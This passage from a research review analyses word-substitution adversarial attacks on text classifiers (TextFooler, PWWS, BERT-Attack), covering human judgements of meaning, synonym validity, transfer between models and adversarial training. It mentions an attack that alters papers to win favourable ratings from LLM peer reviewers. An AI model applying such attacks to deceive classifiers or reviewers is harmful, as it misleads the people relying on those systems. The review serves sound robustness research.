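An appendix to the same article gives a different breakdown of the 26,600 swaps, with 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in the wrong one. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. By either count, at most about a fifth of PWWS's swaps are synonyms for the sense in the text. The shares were nearly the same in attacks on a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT).

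Sorting the senses by program introduces its own errors. If the program picks the wrong sense for a word, it puts a good replacement in the wrong category. WordNet also separates closely related senses, so a synonym listed under one may still fit a sentence that uses another.

To examine TextFooler's candidate replacements, Chiang and Lee took the words it had replaced in AG News texts and collected each word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. The table shows the average make-up of these lists.

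| Type of candidate | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym for another sense | 1.01 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

About one candidate in 136 is a synonym for the right sense. TextFooler's filters didn't make up for this. Of the swaps it made against BERT, 0.8% were synonyms for the right sense, and 90.9% had none of the listed relations to the original word.

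### Is WordNet too narrow a test?

Chiang and Lee defend WordNet as a minimum requirement. They accept that a listed synonym may not fit its context, but argue that a non-synonym is less likely to be a valid replacement. They don't settle how human raters would judge the large "none of these" group.

*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that the best substitute for a word is the one that fits the meaning of the whole sentence, which may not be the closest word in a thesaurus. It introduces a method for finding such substitutes and tests it on a text classifier, which performs nearly the same on the altered texts as on the originals. The substitutes weren't chosen to fool the classifier, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would perform under attack.

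The human ratings support the objection that WordNet is too narrow. According to WordNet, about 20% of PWWS's swaps were synonyms for the right sense of the word, compared with 0.8% of TextFooler's. Yet Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context and only 13% of PWWS's. Most of the TextFooler swaps they accepted therefore can't have been such synonyms. And if 20% of PWWS's swaps were, the raters must have rejected some of them. The two studies used different samples, but the gap between 0.8% and 24% is too large for that to explain.

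Some of the gap may come from word forms. WordNet lists "define" but not "defines", so "defines" can fail the lookup even when it correctly replaces "sets". Chiang and Lee partly correct for this when they examine words suggested by BERT, but they don't describe doing the same for the embedding neighbours.

The dictionary check still helps to explain why raters marked down PWWS's substitutions in context. The 0.8% figure for TextFooler shows that "synonym" is the wrong name for its replacements, but people accept far more of them than that figure suggests.

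### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest human study of these attacks, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They tested nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. The 378 participants first saw texts one at a time, without knowing which were altered, and later compared altered texts with their originals.

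| Measure | Originals | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 88.8% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 | – | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Readers saw added grammar errors | – | 50.5% | 48.0% |

These results are close to those of Morris and colleagues. Readers were suspicious of 61.5% of TextFooler's texts in this study and 57% in theirs, and of about a fifth of the originals in both. Human readers and LanguageTool both found added errors in about half of TextFooler's outputs, though the texts differed. In general, however, LanguageTool is not a good substitute for readers. Across all nine attacks, it found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers reported added errors in 40.6%.

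Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. PWWS caused a clear 14-point drop in accuracy. The share of texts needed to explain that drop depends on how the attack changed them. If it reversed their sentiment, readers' accuracy on those texts would fall from 88.8% to 11.2%, and 18% of the texts would explain the drop. If it made the sentiment unreadable, readers would guess and be right half the time, so it would take 36% of the texts. The same calculation for TextFooler gives 4% to 7%. With roughly 210 ratings per attack, the true accuracies could differ from the measured ones by several points.

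The survey deliberately included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words replaced, so heavily altered texts are probably more common in it than in ordinary attack results. This may have lowered the ratings for meaning, which fell as the number of swaps rose. It shouldn't have affected the labels much, because readers' accuracy didn't correlate with the number of swaps.

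One of the survey's findings may be backwards. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with some surprise, that readers saw grammar errors more often in texts they took for human writing. The question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. The comparison between attacks also suggests a reversal. BERT-Attack has the lowest error rate on this question (23.7%) but the highest rate of added errors when readers could see the original (55.4%). CLARE, another attack that takes its replacements from a language model, has the highest rate on the first measure (53.8%) and the lowest on the second (16.4%). The figures for added errors come from a separate question, so this problem doesn't affect them.

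### Ratings of newer attacks

Later attacks have not solved the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with suggestions from a language model. Human judges found that only 7% of its outputs preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changed meanings to the language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence, including antonyms. It attributes the nonsense largely to the removed words. Almost all of the judged texts came from attacks on a classifier already trained against such attacks, and harder targets may force an attack to do more damage to the text.

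The same attack had scored well on automatic measures, as is common in this literature. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses TextFooler to alter research papers so that language models acting as peer reviewers rate them more favourably. The altered sentences have an average BERTScore above 0.98, which the article treats as evidence that they keep their meaning. This evidence is weak, because a sentence usually scores well when most of its words are unchanged.

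*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge five attacks that have access only to the victim classifier's predicted label. The paper's measure of whether the original label still applies ranges from 60.6% to 66.2% on altered MR sentences, while GPT-4o labels 91.5% of the unaltered sentences correctly. At most 38% of the altered sentences passed the paper's fluency test. GPT-4o is also a language model, so a wrong label from it could mean that the attack changed the sentiment or that the same words misled GPT-4o.

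### Why the ratings disagree

The four studies that collected ratings of TextFooler's effect on meaning used different scales, so the table converts their averages to a scale from 0 (the worst possible rating) to 1 (the best). The conversion is rough because "somewhat agree" on one scale has no exact equivalent on another.

| Study | What raters judged | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether two texts are similar | 0.91 (MR), 0.86 (SNLI) | – |
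| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning of a passage | 0.57 | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether a short altered text preserves the meaning | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap preserves the meaning of a fragment | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The largest gap is between the study that asked about similarity and the three that asked about meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. For this reason, they expect a ready-made Mechanical Turk form, with ratings from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", to overstate how well synonym attacks preserve meaning.

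Raters can still misunderstand a question about meaning. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They had apparently judged whether both words fit the same context. The researchers then added an explanation and test questions to catch careless workers.

The amount of text raters see also matters. Whole passages scored 0.57 and fragments scored 0.41, even though a passage with several swaps should score lower than a fragment with one, because any of the swaps could spoil it. Raters of a long review probably give credit for everything that stayed the same, while raters of an 11-word fragment have little to look at except the swap. The studies also used different texts and raters, so the amount of text shown may not explain the whole difference.

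Text length probably also explains why PWWS's changes seemed hard to notice in its original tests. PWWS replaced about 4% of the words in long IMDB reviews, leaving most sentences unchanged. The texts in the 2023 survey had at most 50 words each, and PWWS had replaced up to 40% of the words in a text.

### Same label, different meaning

BERT makes a mistake when its prediction differs from the correct label, whether or not the altered text keeps every detail of the original meaning. Counting all attacks that preserve the label therefore gives a very different result from counting only those that preserve the meaning. TextFooler flipped BERT's prediction on 745 of 1,000 MR sentences, leaving it with 11.5% accuracy. If 4% to 7% of those sentences lost their original sentiment, as the survey results suggest, and their flips are not counted as errors, BERT's accuracy under attack rises to between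 14% and 17%. If only the 4% of attacks that are valid by Hauser and colleagues' standard count, it rises to about 83%. Both estimates are rough because they apply results from other texts or victim models to MR, but no plausible correction would close the gap between them.

The label standard also has a weakness, because the survey made readers choose "positive" or "negative" even when a text was barely intelligible. A correct label therefore doesn't mean that the reader found the text a reasonable input for a classifier. Still, enough of the sentiment was left for readers to label 86% of the TextFooler texts correctly, although DistilBERT had misclassified all of them.

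An attacker who wants to deceive people as well as a classifier must also avoid making readers suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a phishing email, which fails if its odd vocabulary alerts the recipient. Readers suspected more than 60% of the texts from both TextFooler and PWWS, so these attacks would often fail in that setting even when the text's true label is unchanged.

In entailment, changing the meaning of a text is much more likely to change the correct label. Jin and colleagues' judges gave a different label to 15% of the altered SNLI pairs. If BERT's changed predictions on those pairs don't count as errors, its accuracy under attack rises from 4.0% to about 17%. That correction may be too large, because people also disagree about unaltered pairs, and the article doesn't report how often these judges did.

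## What changing the victim model reveals

Readers can still label most TextFooler outputs correctly, so damaged meaning can't fully explain why classifiers mislabel them. Researchers have proposed that a classifier may rely on a few cue words and fail when an attack replaces them, or that it may handle the replacements badly because they were rare or absent in its training data. Experiments that change the victim model help test these explanations. For example, if unfamiliar words are the main problem, training the model on such words should stop most attacks.

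### Cue words and rare words

A cue word occurs more often with one label than with the others, whether or not it determines the correct label. Jin and colleagues cite Niven and Kao's 2019 finding that BERT attends to such statistical cues. An example from the PWWS attacks is the number 7 in favourable film reviews.

Hauser and colleagues looked up the original words and their replacements in the data they used to fine-tune BERT. In the table, a word favours the correct class if it makes up a larger share of the words in that class than in any other. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model.

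| Dataset and attack | Median occurrences, original | Median occurrences, replacement | Favours correct class, original | Favours correct class, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67.3% | 24.6% |
| AG News, PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 65.9% | 22.9% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 72.8% | 44.6% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 74.6% | 33.8% |
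| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75.3% | 35.6% |

Both explanations fit these figures. TextFooler and PWWS replace common words with words that are rare in BERT's fine-tuning data, and they replace words that favour the correct class with words that mostly don't. If words favoured classes at random, 25% would favour the correct one on AG News, which has four classes, and 50% on Yelp, which has two. TextFooler's replacements are close to those levels, so they mainly remove evidence for the correct class. PWWS's are well below them, so they also add evidence for a wrong class. The measured percentages are rough, because a word that occurs only 18 times can favour a class by chance.

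Hauser and colleagues note that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The toy classifier with one weight per word is a bag-of-words model. BERT is supposed to do better because it represents each word in context and was pretrained on billions of words.

BERT-Attack shows that an attack can succeed without rare words. On Yelp, its replacements were nearly as common as the original words, yet it fooled BERT on 93.5% of reviews. However, its filters are very loose, and human raters accepted only 7% of its swaps in context. Many of its successes may therefore come from changing a review's meaning.

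### Random rare synonyms do little harm

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) compares PWWS with two cruder attacks. Both replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms, but one picks the synonym at random and the other picks the most damaging one. The table shows results on IMDB for RoBERTa, which classified 93.4% of the original reviews correctly. Each frequency is the average natural logarithm of the words' counts in the training data.

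| Attack | Log frequency, original words | Log frequency, replacements | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

The typical PWWS replacement was about 12 times as rare as the word it replaced, a gap of 2.5 in log frequency. When Mozes and colleagues left out replacements that never occur in the training data, the gap was still 1.9, or a factor of about 7.

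But the random synonyms were even rarer and did little harm. The first two attacks inserted almost equally rare words, yet one left RoBERTa with twice the accuracy of the other. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is, so any attack that uses a thesaurus tends to insert rare words. The damage in these tests came mainly from choosing synonyms for their effect on the classifier.

Mozes and colleagues also tried to undo the attacks by replacing each rare word with the most common of its synonyms and nearest neighbours. In one attack, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction switched from positive to negative. The method restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again predicted positive, with 99.9% confidence. On IMDB reviews that PWWS had attacked, the method raised RoBERTa's accuracy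 from 41.0% to 75.4%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 percentage points.

Words that never occurred in the training data account for only part of the drop in accuracy. On a CNN, replacing just those words raised accuracy under PWWS from 10.2% to 27.4%, whereas the full method raised it to 70.2%. The full method also chooses its replacements more carefully, which may explain some of the difference.

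Other changes also undo the attacks, which makes these recoveries weaker evidence that rare words cause the wrong predictions. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each text that had fooled BERT. In each copy, they replaced 40% of the words, excluding stop words, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, and they added up BERT's scores for the copies. This lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 10.3% on AG News and from 90.5% to 6.1% on Yelp. The procedure doesn't favour common words, so it probably inserted many new rare ones, but it still reversed most of the wrong predictions.

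The same procedure lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts from 94.6% to 87.9% on AG News and from 97.3% to 94.5% on Yelp. BERT can therefore handle many odd words if nobody chose them to mislead it, at least when it can combine its scores over several copies of a text. The figures for attacked texts don't measure how well the procedure would work as a defence, because TextFooler had attacked BERT alone. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, including the random replacements.

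An attacker who tries many altered versions of a text can find an error even in an accurate classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of the altered versions correctly and the attacker tries 150. If the errors are independent, the classifier has a 22% chance (0.99^150) of getting all 150 right, so the attacker has a 78% chance of finding at least one error. In practice the errors are not independent, but a greedy attack also has an advantage over random guessing because it builds each swap on the most damaging ones so far.

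### Do the altered texts fool other models?

If an attack destroyed the evidence for a text's label, every competent classifier should misclassify the altered text. Jin and colleagues tested this by taking texts that had fooled one model and giving them to two others. The table compares each model's accuracy on those texts with its accuracy on the original test examples.

| Dataset | Model tested | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on texts that fooled another model |
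|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 74.9% (LSTM), 84.1% (BERT) |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% (CNN), 85.1% (BERT) |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% (CNN), 87.9% (LSTM) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% (ESIM), 58.2% (BERT) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% (InferSent), 54.6% (BERT) |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% (InferSent), 59.3% (ESIM) |

Most of TextFooler's effect on IMDB is specific to the model it queried. BERT did almost as well on reviews that had fooled the CNN as on ordinary reviews. The CNN and the LSTM correctly classified about 85% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, so those reviews still contained enough evidence for much simpler models. BERT's errors on them were therefore mostly real errors, even if the wording had become strange or some details had changed.

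Adversarial examples transfer between models much more on SNLI, where accuracy fell by 22 to 35 points. The attack probably changed the correct label of some pairs, since human judges gave a different label to 15% of the SNLI pairs they checked. That can't explain the whole drop, so the models probably share some weaknesses too. Reliance on cue words is a plausible one, because all three models learned from the same sentence pairs.

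The comparison slightly understates how much the attack lowers other models' accuracy. TextFooler attacks only texts that the first model classified correctly, and these are probably easier than average for the other models too.

In three of the four possible comparisons in Jin and colleagues' results, texts made to fool BERT fooled the target model less often than texts made to fool another model. These figures don't support their claim that texts made to fool BERT transfer better than those made to fool the weaker models.

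Adversarial texts from TextFooler and PWWS transfer poorly partly because both attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. This usually leaves the text close to the queried model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Ren and colleagues took PWWS texts that had fooled one CNN trained on IMDB and tested them on two other CNNs and an LSTM. When they made every attack replace 10% of the words, instead of PWWS's usual 4% or so, the PWWS texts transferred significantly better than those from the other attacks. The words that PWWS ranks highest therefore seem to affect the predictions of several models, even though the exact swaps that flip one model's prediction often don't flip another's.

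### Retraining on attack outputs

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels. It can also help test the proposed causes, because it exposes the classifier both to the unfamiliar words and to texts without their usual cues. The results conflict, even for the same attack on the same dataset.

Jin and colleagues collected TextFooler outputs that had fooled BERT on the MR and SNLI training sets, retrained BERT with those texts added, and attacked the new model. Its accuracy under attack was 18.7% on MR, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on SNLI, up from 4.0%. The attack also had to replace more words (21.0% on MR, up from 16.7%). Both accuracy gains are small, since the new model still mislabeled more than 80% of the MR sentences under attack.

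Morris and colleagues repeated the MR experiment with 7,382 TextFooler outputs added to the 9,595 original training sentences. They trained five models on each version of the data, starting from different random settings, and found no significant change in robustness. Adding 825 outputs from TFAdjusted, their version of TextFooler with stricter filters, didn't help either.

Robustness varied a lot between the five models and between epochs (passes through the training data). Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one after adding the altered texts. This is plausible but unconfirmed. A gain of 7.2 points on 1,000 test sentences is too large to be explained by the choice of sentences, but chance variation between training runs could produce it.

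Retraining on more altered texts doesn't always make a classifier more robust. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the full training sets of AG News and Yelp, which produced 103,026 and 179,335 altered texts. Retraining on these texts lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but raised it from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. They suggest that the Yelp texts were less useful for training because attacks on Yelp change fewer words.

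All three groups generated the altered texts once, before retraining. Each text is only one of the many ways to alter a sentence. When TextFooler attacks the retrained model, it can search for other replacements that this model handles badly.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, instead generated new altered texts in every epoch. They trained DistilBERT for one epoch on the original texts and four on attack outputs. They compared outputs from TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words. The table shows accuracy under attack.

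| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| MR | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |

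Training on TextFooler outputs helped against PWWS about as much as against TextFooler. PWWS takes its candidate replacements from a different source, so the model must have learned something more general than the replacements TextFooler uses most often. After this training, accuracy on unaltered MR sentences fell from 83.7% to 80.5%.

Training on misspelled words, which are also unfamiliar, helped much less, and extending it to 20 epochs didn't close the gap. The model therefore seems to need examples of the kind of word the attack will use, not just exposure to unfamiliar words in general.

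Ren and colleagues reported that adding up to 4,000 PWWS outputs to the training data made an IMDB CNN more accurate on ordinary and altered reviews. They don't state whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained CNN. If they reused texts that had fooled the original CNN, the gain on altered reviews is weak evidence of robustness. Jin and colleagues' transfer tests show that an IMDB model can correctly classify 75% to 90% of texts that fooled a different model, even without adversarial training, so the retrained CNN might do better on the old texts simply because it is a different model.

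### Training on random neighbours

Hauser and colleagues also tried a cheaper kind of training that never runs an attack. For each batch of texts, it works as follows:

1. Use gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most to the prediction, and leave out stop words.
2. For each remaining word, collect the neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
3. Replace the word with one of these neighbours, chosen with a probability proportional to one minus its similarity.
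4. Train on both the original and the altered texts, using the original labels.

The choice in step 3 is random but favours less similar words, as the attacks do. If a word has two neighbours with similarities of 0.5 and 0.9, the method picks the less similar one five times out of six.

This training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp, while BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. On AG News, it took about 5.5 hours and worked slightly better than retraining on stored TextFooler outputs, which took 45 hours. Retraining on stored outputs hadn't helped at all on Yelp.

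The result supports the idea that unfamiliar words contribute to BERT's errors. The training texts contained replacements like TextFooler's, but nobody had selected them for their effect on BERT, and training on them with the correct labels was enough to stop many attacks. However, the method replaces the most important words in each text, which should teach BERT to depend less on any single cue. This would also help if BERT's errors came from relying too heavily on cue words, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The comparison would also have been fairer if the ordinary model had trained for twelve epochs, like the augmented one, instead of two.

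Some of the gain may come from BERT ignoring real changes in meaning. At a similarity of 0.5, the neighbours include many poor substitutes, and the method keeps the original training label whichever one it inserts. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words replaced may not be a valid input.

Augmentation also helped against attacks with stricter filters, which let through fewer poor substitutes. The table shows TextFooler's success rates. In the last two rows, the sentence filter compares each altered text with the original instead of with the previous version.

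| Minimum word and sentence similarity | AG News, ordinary | AG News, augmented | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.878, usual comparison | 85.0% | 52.4% | 90.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 and 0.878, compared with original | 25.0% | 16.1% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| 0.8 and 0.90, compared with original | 7.5% | 4.5% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

The relative reduction is similar across rows within each dataset, at 35% to 40% on AG News and 67% to 74% on Yelp. Loose filters and unfamiliar replacements therefore seem to contribute separately to TextFooler's success. Even among the closest replacements, BERT can learn to handle many of the words that fool it.

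About half of the attacks on AG News still succeeded after augmentation. Random replacement covers only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so the attack can still find some that BERT misclassifies. BERT may also still rely on cue words. The attack replaces about a quarter of the words in an average AG News text, so in other cases it may have removed the story's topic altogether, which more training should not be expected to fix.

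### Newer classifiers

Researchers still use TextFooler and PWWS, but mostly on small models, so there is little evidence on larger language models. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* justifies using such old attacks by noting that the TextAttack library offers few newer ones. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler to BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, the largest of which has 250 million parameters.

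Belde and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, attacking six models in 2025. Their baseline attack ranks words by deletion score, like TextFooler, and replaces them with WordNet synonyms, like PWWS. It has no similarity filter and no limit on the number of swaps. The table shows its success rate, with the share of words replaced in brackets.

| Victim | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
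| DistilBERT | 99% (7%) | 98% (11%) | 73% (26%) | 78% (17%) |
| DeBERTa | 70% (7%) | 95% (15%) | 78% (28%) | 91% (19%) |
| GPT-2 | 90% (12%) | 96% (12%) | 72% (27%) | 95% (16%) |
| GPT-Neo | 98% (8%) | 97% (11%) | 71% (26%) | 95% (15%) |
| T5 | 99% (8%) | 74% (20%) | 67% (29%) | 90% (18%) |
| Llama 3 | 98% (7%) | – | 67% (28%) | – |

Llama 3 was hardly more robust than DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model. It correctly classified 92% of the IMDB reviews before the attack and only about 2% afterwards. On AG News, its accuracy fell from 96% to about 32%.

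These rates include many heavily altered texts. In the AG News texts that fooled Llama 3, the attack replaced 28% of the words, or about 12 words in a text of average length. The altered texts had an average similarity of only 0.72 to the originals, but Belde and colleagues recorded similarity without using it as a filter. Limiting the number of swaps lowered the success rate sharply. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the rate was 99% without a limit, 56% with at most 15 swaps and 27% with at most five.

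Some newer encoders seem more robust on IMDB. PWWS fooled DistilBERT on 100% of the reviews but DeBERTa on only 56%. Mozes and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa also imply a success rate of about 56%. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* reports 97.6% for BERT. Stricter filters can't explain the difference, because PWWS has no similarity filter, though the studies may have used different versions of the attack. The advantage doesn't extend to Yelp or AG News, where PWWS succeeded about as often against DeBERTa as against DistilBERT (97% and 99% on Yelp, 63% and 62% on AG News).

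Tests in other languages are harder to interpret. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, ran TextFooler on five Bangla sentiment classifiers. Its success rate ranged from 20.6% on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, to 39.6% on BanglishBERT. These rates are far below those for English, but all five models had already received adversarial training, and the paper gives no TextFooler results for the models without it. Ahmed and colleagues also required a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a multilingual sentence encoder. The low rates could come from the training, the similarity requirement, the models or the smaller supply of good Bangla synonyms.
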